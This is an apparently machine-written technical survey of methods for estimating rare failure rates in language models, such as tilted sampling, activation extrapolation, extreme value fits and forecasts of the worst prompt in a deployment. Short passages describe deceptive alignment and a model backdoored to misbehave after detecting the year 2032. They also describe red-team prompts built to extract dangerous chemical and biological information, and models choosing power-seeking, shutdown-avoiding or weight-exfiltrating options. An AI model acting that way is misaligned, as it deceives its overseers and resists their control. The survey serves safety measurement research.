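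### Tilting the distribution toward extreme scores

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, take finished outputs and edit them. They want samples from a *tilted* distribution, in which the probability of each text is its original probability multiplied by e^(b × score) and rescaled. A larger b favors higher scores. To draw from it, they use *transition path sampling*, a method from chemistry:

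1. Start with a complete text and cut it at a random position.
2. Let the model write a new ending.
3. Keep the new text if its score is higher. If it is lower, keep it with probability e^(−b × drop in score), and otherwise go back to the old text.

For texts of equal length, the model's probabilities cancel out of this rule, so a tester can apply it through an ordinary API that returns only generated text.

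The researchers raised b in ten stages and then combined all the samples with the *multistate Bennett acceptance ratio* (MBAR). The importance weights depend on each tilted distribution's rescaling constant, which is unknown. MBAR estimates these constants together by solving a set of equations that uses the samples from every stage.

They tested this on TinyStories-8M by estimating how often it writes text that is very hard to read, according to a standard readability formula. Naive sampling and tilted sampling each generated over 400 million tokens. Tilted sampling reached scores that naive sampling never produced in 4.1 million texts, where the estimated densities were orders of magnitude lower. Its confidence intervals in the tail were also much narrower relative to the estimates.

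The intervals don't cover every error, because each text is an edited version of the one before and a short run may not reach all kinds of text. When the researchers compared full runs with runs half as long, some tail estimates changed by almost as much as the estimates themselves. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Many of the least readable sampled texts repeated a single syllable dozens of times, and the model assigned some of them a fairly high probability. A developer could catch such texts with a simple filter for repeated tokens. Readability suits the method because it changes gradually as the text changes. For behaviors that are absent from nearly all outputs, Dorman and colleagues say that a tester would first have to construct a substitute measure that also changes gradually.

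### Counting the tokens that the model did not choose

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, but counting failures in its outputs uses only the tokens it draws. Suppose the failure is writing a certain forbidden word, which is a single token. We can add up the probability that the model gave the word at each position. This total has the same average as the number of times the word appears. A position where the word has a probability of one in a million adds 0.000001 to the total, whereas counting would almost always add 0.

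*Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this idea. To estimate how often a phrase occurs, the method starts at each position in an output and multiplies the probabilities of the phrase's remaining tokens. The paper estimates the frequencies of 7,647 phrases, using 4,000 GPT-2 outputs for each. For half of the 3,700 phrases where the comparison was reliable enough, the method needed at most 1.3% of the computation that naive sampling would need for the same accuracy. Phrases of seven or more tokens never appeared in four million naive samples, but the method still gave an estimate for each.

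For failures that depend on the whole text, the ideal is again ψ, which would give us the answer with no error if we knew it for every partial output. Re and colleagues trained simple predictors of ψ and added them to the readability experiment of Dorman and colleagues. The variance fell by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 texts to the original 6.7 million. The gain is much smaller than for phrases, presumably because one token gives little information about the readability of a whole story. The method could help more with an insecure function call than with a subtly misleading argument.

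### Searching inputs and extrapolating activations

So far the prompt has been fixed and the output has varied. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the opposite case, where the input is a random string of tokens and the model always picks its highest-scoring next token. Picking a particular token, such as a closing bracket, counts as a failure, and the paper estimates the share of inputs that cause it.

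"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests its methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight input distributions. It estimates the true rates by running each model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, and tests the methods on output tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method can run the model only about 65,000 times, so naive sampling would usually return zero.

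Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and then apply importance weights. *Independent token gradient importance sampling* (ITGIS) uses gradients to find which tokens at each position would raise the target's score and samples those tokens more often, treating positions as independent. *Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling* (MHIS) changes an input step by step and tends to keep changes that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

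The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolate it, so they don't require finding such an input. The simpler one takes the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, and assumes that this gap follows a normal distribution. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target token scores highest only when the gap is more than five standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 2.9×10⁻⁷. With a standard deviation of 2.5, the probability would be 3.2×10⁻⁵, about a hundred times as high, so small errors in the fit can greatly change the estimate.

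*Quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD) uses the whole final activation, the list of numbers that the model's last matrix converts into token scores:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the final activations.
2. *Whiten* them, which means shifting and rescaling them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Choose a direction that points toward the region where the target token wins.
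4. Split each activation into a part a along this direction and a remainder b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations, and compute the share of them in which the target wins.

With 65,000 inputs, there are more than four billion pairs of a and b. For a given b, the target wins over a single range of values of a, so sorting those values avoids checking every pair.

The combinations are realistic only if a and b are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. If some inputs produce a very large a and others a very large b, but none produce both, QLD would still combine the two and count failures that no input can cause. Taking more samples doesn't remove this error.

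In the results, the input searches beat both extrapolation methods, and all four methods beat naive sampling. This may not carry over to other failures, because the searches used gradients of the target token's score, which rises smoothly as an input gets closer to producing the token.

### The case for estimates without observed failures

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce the worst behavior of AI systems, including deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. A developer could train a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe even if none had ever occurred in testing.

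*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Splitting would not help here, because the model's behavior gives no sign of a failure until the trigger appears. Hilton argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that only observe its behavior.

Wu and Hilton use a cryptographic hash function to show that estimating a failure's probability can be easier than finding an example. Suppose a model fails only on prompts whose hash starts with 40 zeros. No known search finds such a prompt faster than guessing, and a billion random prompts would have a 0.1% chance of including one. But someone who recognized the hash function in the model's computation would estimate the failure rate at 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, without seeing any failures.

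ARC's later theoretical work shows that, in a simple setting, a network's expected output can be estimated without samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) considers plain feedforward networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its method describes the input distribution by its *cumulants* and works out how each layer transforms them. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and higher ones measure departures from a normal distribution.

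The effect of a matrix multiplication on cumulants can be calculated exactly. Nonlinear steps need an approximation, which starts by treating the values as normally distributed. For example, a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, turns a standard normal input into an output with mean 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Tracking more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more compute.

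Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and small enough target errors, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given average error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256 and four hidden layers, the method beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events became rarer.

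Training gives a language model's weights structure that these networks lack, and nobody can write down the distribution of user prompts as a formula. The method also seems to become less accurate as networks get deeper. The researchers conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K keeps the relative squared error at most proportional to (depth/width)^K.

The 2024 experiments on trained transformers are evidence against ARC's approach. Activation extrapolation, the method closer to ARC's ideas, did worse than the search for inputs that ARC hopes to make unnecessary. The extrapolation methods were early and simple, so better ones may still outperform the search. But estimates of this kind treat parts of a computation as independent unless the analysis finds a connection between them, and more work may not remove this weakness. If the analysis misses a learned connection that makes failures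 far more common, the estimate will be far too low, and there will be no failed sample to reveal the error.

### Splitting in activation space

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu return to the single-token task and apply splitting to the final activations. Activations are continuous, so small random changes are easy to make. The gap between the target's score and the highest other score also shows progress long before the target has the highest score.

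The method, *gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting* (GA-AMLS), first models the whitened activations from ordinary inputs, fitting each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails than a normal one. It then raises the required gap in stages. At each stage, it discards activations below the current level, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them typical of the fitted distribution. In tuning, versions with a normal distribution had a median loss about five times as high.

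Splitting is unbiased for the fitted distribution only under ideal conditions, and the fitted distribution can be wrong. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The method also treats the whitened coordinates as independent, but this assumption is part of an explicit model that a user can replace. Splitting may also reach activations that don't correspond to any text, in which case it counts failures that can't happen. QLD has the same problem.

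On the benchmark, the input searches often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS was closest to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

### How the scoring rule changes the winner

The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS depends on the adjustable exponent in the loss that Parulekar and Liu propose, which the section on counting failures introduced. If p is the true probability, p̂ the estimate, a the exponent and ε the small constant that keeps the loss finite at zero, the loss is

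p^(a−2) × ∫ |t − p| / (t + ε)^a dt, with the integral running between p̂ and p.

The factor in front makes a tenfold error cost about the same at every rate. At a = 1.5 the loss is almost symmetric, so an estimate ten times too high costs the same as one ten times too low. At a = 2 and ε = 0 it is the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which Wu and Hilton used. With the values of ε from the paper's main comparison, the penalties for a true rate of one in ten million are:

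| Estimate | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 330 | 300,000 |

At a = 1.5, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss for the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD for the two-layer model. At a = 2, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

The table also helps explain why the input searches, which came first in 2024, no longer do. A single estimate of zero adds as much loss as a hundred tenfold errors at a = 1.5, and far more at a = 2. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting every estimate x to Ax^c + B before scoring it, with A, B and c chosen to minimize the loss against the true probabilities. This turns a zero into a reasonable guess for a rare token. A developer who doesn't know the true rates can't make that adjustment, so the original ranking places methods that often return zero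 too high.

The reference rates are also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A target token with a rate of one in a billion occurs about four times across 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference rate has a relative error of 48%. This is still small compared with the methods' errors, whose spread across tokens ranged from a factor of about 4 to more than 1,000.

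## Fitting the tail with extreme value theory

The activation methods in the previous section extrapolate from a distribution that researchers picked, such as a normal or a Student-t. Extreme value theory gives a reason to pick a particular one, because far enough out, the tails of most distributions have nearly the same form, with one parameter for scale and one for shape. A tester can fit these two parameters to the moderately bad losses in a sample and extend the curve to losses too rare for the sample to contain. This method needs graded losses, but it doesn't need an altered model or access to activations.

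### Two limit theorems

The older theorem is about the largest of n independent draws, M_n. This maximum usually keeps growing with n, so the theorem shifts and rescales it. Suppose that for some constants a_n > 0 and b_n, the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n approaches a limit that spreads over more than one point. Then, apart from a shift and a change of scale, the limit must be

H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

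which becomes exp(−e^(−x)) when the tail shape ξ is zero.

For example, if losses are exponential with mean 1, the chance that all n draws are below x + ln n is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows, so ξ is 0. For the Pareto distribution used earlier, where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x², dividing the maximum by √n gives a limit with ξ = 0.5.

The newer theorem, from 1974 and 1975, is about losses above a threshold u. If the condition on maxima holds, then as u rises toward the largest possible loss, the excess Y = X − u of the losses above u approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution*:

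P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

The scale σ depends on the threshold. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, and a negative ξ caps the excess at −σ/ξ. The mean excess is σ/(1−ξ) if ξ is below 1 and infinite otherwise.

Both theorems assume independent draws from a single distribution. Troop and colleagues say essentially all distributions commonly used in applications meet the condition on maxima. But the theorems describe a limit, and a tester can't use them to work out how high the threshold has to be for a given model.

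### From the fit to the tail mean

The *peaks-over-threshold* method treats the limit as exact above the chosen threshold. Let k of n losses exceed u, so that k/n estimates the chance of exceeding it, and let s = k/(nα). This ratio says how far the method extrapolates. The tail quantile q is the loss at which the fitted chance of exceedance has fallen to α:

q = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1).

The tail mean is q plus the average excess over q. A generalized Pareto tail keeps its shape when we raise the threshold, and its scale changes from σ to σ + ξ(q − u). The average excess over q is this new scale divided by 1−ξ, so

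tail mean = q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

When ξ = 0, the quantile is u + σ ln s and the tail mean is σ higher. The formulas require s ≥ 1, and the tail mean also requires ξ < 1.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 losses exceed a threshold of 3 and the fitted scale is 1. The answer then depends on ξ:

| Shape ξ | Tail quantile, α = 0.001 | Tail mean, α = 0.001 | Tail mean, α = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
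| 0 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 52 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 20.4 | 316 |

We can't distinguish these rows well with a sample of this size. With k excesses, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1+ξ)/√k, which is 0.17 for 50 excesses and ξ = 0.2. If we hold the scale at 1, moving ξ down and up by one standard error gives tail means of 8.3 and 18.5 for α = 0.001, which differ by more than a factor of two.

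In a real fit, samples that give too high a shape tend to give too low a scale, so the two errors partly cancel. The variance formula of Troop and colleagues accounts for this and gives a standard error of 3.7 and a 95% interval from 4.4 to 18.9. The lower end is implausible because it is well below the fitted quantile of 8.9. The interval is also symmetric, whereas the uncertainty in estimates this far into the tail usually extends further above the estimate than below it.

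Plain averaging would return only the largest loss here, with no usable standard error.

### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds data and makes the fit less noisy, but it also brings in losses that don't yet follow the limiting form. Having 200 losses above the threshold instead of 50, for example, would halve the standard error of ξ, but the shape of the tail among those 200 may differ from its shape further out.

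Normally distributed losses show how slowly a tail can approach its limiting shape. Their limiting shape is 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that fits to normal data give a negative shape in practice. Suppose we had unlimited data from a standard normal and fitted the tail by matching the mean and variance of the worst 5%. The fitted shape would be −0.13. The fitted quantile for α = 0.001 would be 3.09, correct to two decimals. For α = one in a million, it would be 4.37 instead of 4.75, and losses above 4.37 would occur about six times as often as predicted. The fit would also rule out any loss above 5.2. More data at the same threshold would not fix these errors.

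Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold. In their simulations, no method was best for every distribution, and many automatic ones returned the lowest candidate threshold. They also built an oracle that used the true quantile for α = 0.001 to pick the threshold whose estimate came closest to it. Usually, 10% to 13% of the data exceeded the oracle's threshold. They conclude that there is no "correct threshold" because most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail.

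The choice of threshold matters less for some targets than for others. On 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padua, 14 methods that fit a generalized Pareto distribution chose thresholds with 34 to 663 excesses, and their shape estimates ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Yet their estimates of the 100-year rainfall level all fell between 108 and 125 mm. The data cover 139 summers, so this target was within the range of the record, whereas a tester who wants to estimate the worst millionth from a few thousand outputs has to extrapolate much further.

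Training on a fitted tail requires an automatic rule for choosing the threshold, because it has to be chosen again at every step. Troop and colleagues use a rule that Bader, Yan and Zhang published in 2018, and two of the three training methods described below adopt it. The rule fits the distribution at about 20 thresholds, runs a goodness-of-fit test at each, and combines the p-values with a stopping rule called ForwardStop to find the lowest acceptable threshold. ForwardStop is guaranteed to limit the rate of false rejections only when the tests are independent. Belzile and Davison point out that the guarantee doesn't apply here because the tests reuse the same data, although the resulting distortion seems to be small. Passing a test is also weak evidence of a good fit with only a few dozen excesses.

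### Correcting the fit

Troop and colleagues tried to make low thresholds safe to use by estimating the bias and subtracting it. Their method uses two quantities to describe how far the tail is from its limit. The first, A, is the gap between the shape at the current threshold and the limiting shape. The second, ρ, is zero or negative and sets how quickly the gap closes. To halve the gap, the share of losses above the threshold must fall by half if ρ is −1, but to a sixteenth of its value if ρ is −0.25.

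One correction applies to the fitted parameters. On average, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is off by about

A(1+ξ)/((1−ρ)(1+ξ−ρ)),

and a similar formula covers the scale. The other correction applies to the tail mean itself. Even with the right parameters at the threshold, the tail's shape keeps drifting further out, so the extrapolated tail mean is wrong by roughly σ × A × K, where K depends on ξ, ρ and the extrapolation ratio s. The method estimates A and ρ from the sample and subtracts both errors.

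They tested this on 15 heavy-tailed distributions with ξ between 0.4 and 0.67, using 1,000 simulated samples of each. The sample sizes ran from 5,000 to 50,000 and α was 0.002, so a sample contained 10 to 100 tail draws on average. The table shows four of the distributions at the largest size. Each entry gives the average estimate, then the root-mean-square error:

| Distribution | True tail mean | Corrected fit | Uncorrected fit | Plain averaging |
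|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet, ξ = 0.5, ρ = −1 | 44.7 | 44.8; 2.7 | 43.3; 3.4 | 44.5; 7.5 |
| Burr, ξ = 0.67, ρ = −2.2 | 190 | 190; 14 | 187; 19 | 193; 129 |
| Burr, ξ = 0.67, ρ = −0.44 | 176 | 141; 49 | 220; 59 | 173; 81 |
| Burr, ξ = 0.67, ρ = −0.25 | 125 | 90; 49 | 236; 134 | 121; 64 |

At this size the corrected fit had the lowest error for all 15 distributions, and another method had lower error only in a few cases with 5,000 draws. The uncorrected fit could be worse than plain averaging. In the last row, its estimate was nearly double the true tail mean, and its error was twice that of plain averaging.

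For the three distributions with ρ closest to zero, the corrected fit's estimates averaged 18% to 28% below the truth, while plain averages were within about 3% of it. The error figures don't show this bias. A tester who measures one model once may accept it because the estimates scatter less. Bias matters more than scatter in training, so the estimator with the lower error isn't necessarily the better objective there.

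Belzile and Davison's review suggests that the correction can miss because estimates of ρ are typically "far too noisy to be useful". They find that methods that fix ρ at a negative value are more stable. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 95% of the time for 11 of the distributions, but only 73% of the time for the last one in the table.

When no threshold gives an acceptable shape, the method falls back on plain averaging. Troop and colleagues interpret this failure as a sign that ξ may be 1 or more, in which case the true tail mean is infinite. The fallback still returns a finite number, so a developer should record how often the method uses it.

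### Gradients from a fitted tail

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, fit the tail at each step of a training loop. Their algorithm simulates a batch of runs, picks a threshold and computes the fitted tail mean. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, simulates again with the same random seed, refits at the same threshold, and divides the change in the tail mean by the change in the parameter. It repeats this for every parameter, which limits the method to policies with only a few.

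They first tried it on a problem with a single parameter θ and a known answer. Losses followed a generalized Pareto distribution with scale (θ − 0.4)² + 2, so the best θ was 0.4 for every shape ξ. With α = 0.002 and 2,000 draws per step, plain averaging used four tail draws per step. Over 50 runs, the error in θ fell faster with the fitted tail than with plain averaging for ξ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the advantage grew with ξ. These tests favor the method because the losses have exactly the form it assumes.

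In the other test, a bank has sold a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a stock at a fixed price, and it trades each week to limit its losses. The policy's only parameter was the share of the option's *gamma* (the part of its risk that comes from large price moves) that the bank pays to remove. A brute-force search with a million simulated paths put the best share at 0.599 for α = 0.001. With 1,000 or 10,000 paths per step, the fitted tail gave much smaller errors than plain averaging, especially with 1,000 paths, where the plain estimate is just the single largest loss. Neither method converged to the best share, which Davar and colleagues attribute to the bias both have in finite samples.

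A neural network has far too many parameters to nudge one at a time. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, therefore make the fit differentiable. Instead of maximizing a likelihood numerically, they match the mean Ȳ and variance S² of the excesses:

ξ̂ = ½(1 − Ȳ²/S²) and σ̂ = Ȳ(1 − ξ̂).

Both are smooth functions of the losses, so software can apply the chain rule from the tail mean back through the fit and the simulated losses to every weight in the network. The threshold stays fixed during this step. If the selection rule finds no acceptable threshold, the algorithm uses the gradient of the plain average instead.

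The estimate ξ̂ is below ½ for any data, so the fitted tail is always too light when the true shape is ½ or more. The algorithm also replaces negative estimates with zero, a cautious choice that treats a bounded tail as exponential.

In a controlled experiment with two parameters, ξ = 0.4 and α = 0.01, the method started at (4, −3) and after 100 steps reached (1.99, −0.99), close to the true optimum of (2, −1). Plain averaging followed a similar path, so the experiment shows that the method works but not that it has an advantage.

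### An exact gradient of an inexact objective

Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that their gradient is exact for the tail mean fitted to the sample, provided that no loss equals the threshold. They add that this does not guarantee a consistent estimate of the true tail mean's gradient. The two gradients can differ greatly even when the tail has exactly the assumed form.

For exponential losses with scale θ = 1, a threshold of 3 and α = 0.001, the true tail mean is 7.91θ, so its gradient is 7.91. When θ rises slightly, every loss grows in proportion, and some losses just below 3 move above it, adding small excesses that keep the average excess close to θ. Differentiation accounts only for the losses that were already above 3. Their excesses all grow and no new small ones are added, so the formula for ξ̂ gives a much lighter tail. In very large batches, the computed gradient is about −3.3, which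 has the wrong sign. If the rule against negative shapes takes effect, it is 19.6.

For the controlled experiment, the same calculation with the threshold at the 80th percentile gives a gradient of 32 per unit of scale instead of 24. Training still reached the optimum because the sign is right and training only had to shrink the scale. Davar and colleagues avoid the problem by using finite differences and recounting the excesses after each perturbation. Tying the threshold to a fixed rank in the batch, and differentiating through the loss at that rank, would also give the correct gradient for the exponential.

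If the tail doesn't have the assumed form, the misfit also biases the gradient. The fit depends mostly on moderately bad losses, so optimization can lower a policy's fitted tail mean by making those losses more uniform, which reduces ξ̂, without changing the policy's worst outcomes.

The hedging results are harder to interpret than the controlled ones. Using α = 0.001, Pérez Mendoza and Godin trained networks to hedge an option that would pay off only if the stock rose by more than 40% in about three months, which in their simulated market mostly required a rare upward jump. During roughly the first 15 of 50 passes, the tail mean on validation data fell faster with the fitted objective and varied less between the four runs. After about 20 passes, the two methods had similar tail means.

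They then compared the trained policies on two sets of new market paths:

| Hedging error | Plain averaging | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 100,000 ordinary paths: largest | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| 3,000 extreme paths: mean | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| 3,000 extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.2 | 35.5 |
| 3,000 extreme paths: largest | 114 | 84 |

The extreme paths are those on which the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%. The advantage on these paths is substantial, and it persisted for training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths. But a policy's own worst 0.1% of outcomes can fall on other paths, for example where it bought too much stock and the price then dropped. Since the validation tail means were similar, the fitted policy may have moved some of its worst losses to other paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the result as an equal reduction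 in overall risk. Even their smallest training set contained about 50 tail losses, so the comparison doesn't test how plain averaging performs with almost no tail losses.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fit to constrain a policy, which maximizes reward while keeping an extreme quantile of its total cost below a limit. They report fewer violations than with competing methods. However, they set the threshold at the average cost, which 37% of runs exceed if costs are exponentially distributed. The limit theorem offers little support for a fit to so much of the distribution. To get more data, they reuse runs from earlier policies and multiply each cost by its importance weight. This preserves the average cost but not the tail, because a cost of 10 with a weight of 3 enters the fit as a cost of 30, which may never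 occur.

### Losses that the theory does not cover

Extreme value theory is useful only with a graded score that rises before a failure happens, such as the elicitation probability of each prompt, which the straight-line forecast in the next section uses. A yes-or-no failure has no tail to extrapolate. A test without failures has no excesses to fit, and if a few failures appear, they all have the same loss of 1, so they carry no information about the tail's shape.

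Whole-number scores cause a milder version of this problem. If a judge rates harm from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 7, the excesses can only be 1, 2 or 3. Some discrete distributions never meet the condition on maxima. For example, if each score on an unlimited scale is half as likely as the score below it, the maximum has no limiting distribution under any rescaling. Belzile and Davison found that rounding had little effect on threshold choice in their simulations, but they simulated finely measured quantities. They recommend treating a rounded value as an interval in the likelihood. The usual goodness-of-fit tests also need adjusting, since their p-values assume unrounded data.

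The most serious gap for AI testing arises when large losses have more than one cause. Suppose a model's losses are exponential with mean 1, except that one use in 10,000 triggers a different kind of failure with a loss of 50. The true tail mean for α = 0.001 is 12.2. A test of 1,000 draws misses this failure 90% of the time, and a typical fit then gives 7.9. For α = 0.0001, the true tail mean is 50 and the fit gives 10.2. Goodness-of-fit tests will usually not reject the fit, because the losses in such a sample are exponential.

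Drawing one such failure moves the estimate from well below the true value to well above it. If the other 49 excesses are ordinary, matching the mean and variance gives a shape of 0.46 and a tail mean of about 26, more than twice the true value.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) make the general point in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that if a model's scores on common inputs provide little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. They separate this error from the error caused by a curved tail. Curvature can raise or lower a forecast, but a missing kind of input always lowers it. Neither a better threshold nor a bias correction helps with the missing inputs, because both use only the losses in the sample.

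## Forecasting the worst prompt at deployment scale

Even when a test produces no failures, some prompts are more likely than others to elicit one. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities from a few hundred prompts to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Their forecasts were usually more accurate than those of a simpler method, but both methods can fail when the test lacks the most dangerous kind of prompt.

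### A line through the ten highest scores

Write p for the elicitation probability of a single prompt. The method has five steps:

1. Draw m test prompts from the same distribution as the deployment prompts, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores. Let S be the share of all prompts that score at least as high as a given score, and estimate it as i/(m+1) for the i-th highest.
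4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares: ln S = aψ + b.
5. Find the score at which the line reaches S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)).

The result is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, and it serves as the forecast for the worst of n prompts. (The paper prints the formula in the last step with the wrong sign on b.)

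The score can be any number, so every forecast converts back to a valid probability. A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6.

Suppose that the fitted slope a is −2 and the intercept b is −10. Then −ln p = 148/√n, which gives these forecasts:

| Prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 23% |
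| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1 million | 86% |
| 1 billion | 99.5% |

Any line that slopes downward predicts that some prompt will succeed almost every time once n is large enough. The method therefore assumes that no model can resist every prompt, which may be false for some behaviors.

The forecast is also sensitive to the slope, and errors of 30% or more are common when only ten scores determine it. If we keep the forecast for 1,000 prompts at 0.9% and change the slope by 30% in either direction, the forecast for 100,000 prompts ranges from 45% to 84%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

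A straight line on this scale is the case of extreme value theory in which the tail shape ξ is zero. The paper argues for that case by analogy with the scaling laws of pretraining, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Searching more prompts resembles doing more optimization, so −ln p for the best prompt might fall in the same way. The analogy makes the line plausible, but only experiments can show whether it holds.

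### Tests on misuse and misaligned actions

For the misuse tests, a variant of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had fine-tuned to be only helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each prompt was meant to extract harmful information about the substance. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models.

Estimating so many tiny probabilities by sampling outputs would have taken too much compute, so most tests defined p as the probability of one fixed sentence that gave the answer. A single pass through the model can compute this. Some tests used only the probability of the sentence's key word, given the words before it. That probability is larger, but it matters only if an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

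The researchers divided the prompts into separate test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared each forecast with the highest p in the deployment set. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, so ordinary prompts largely determine it. They ran similar comparisons for the share of prompts with p above a threshold and for the chance of at least one failure in up to 500,000 prompts. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude:

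| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of prompts above a threshold | 1.0 | 4.1 |

For the worst misuse prompt, the line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

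The average error, 1.7 orders of magnitude, is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Larger tests reduced the average error from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. When the researchers forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from a test of 900, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

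Most of the probabilities in the worst-prompt test must have been very small, because the average error in plain probability was below 0.02. Predicting whether a fixed sentence has a probability of 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁰ is a good test of the line, but it gives little evidence of how well the method predicts a prompt that often works.

The tests of misaligned actions involved larger probabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions under about 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and p was the probability that it chose the option that sought power, avoided shutdown or moved the model's weights or other important information elsewhere. The forecast was too low 24% of the time, compared with about 90% for the baseline. Forecasts matter most when no system prompt in the test makes the bad option more likely than the other. In those cases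 the forecast's average error rose to 0.14 in probability, not far below the baseline's 0.18. When the researchers scored each system prompt on ten questions together, the two methods had similar errors.

The most realistic test sampled outputs instead of computing the probability of a fixed sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered each of 10,000 prompts per substance 100 times, or 500 times when failures were very rare. An output counted as a failure if it contained the key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts, made from 100 to 1,000 prompts, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 when the highest p in the test was used as the forecast. When the highest p was below 50% in the test but above it in deployment, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three-quarters of the time.

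Sampling also adds bias, because the method uses only the highest estimates. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true p of 1%, and a tester estimates p for each from 100 outputs. The ten highest estimates will usually be 4% or more, and the line will extend this random variation as if the prompts really differed. Better estimates of p would reduce this bias. Angell and colleagues propose replacing the fixed sentence with their importance sampling estimates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests its splitting method as another source of estimates.

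Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that can write many and a better one that can write fewer for the same money. Their choice was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often the right one. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast-based choice was right 79% of the time.

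### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum work out where such forecasts go wrong. They subtract the highest score in the deployment set from the forecast score, and prove that for large test sets the difference is approximately

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

All three depend on how fast scores rise as prompts become rarer. In the worked example, the score rises by 0.5 each time prompts become e (about 2.7) times rarer.

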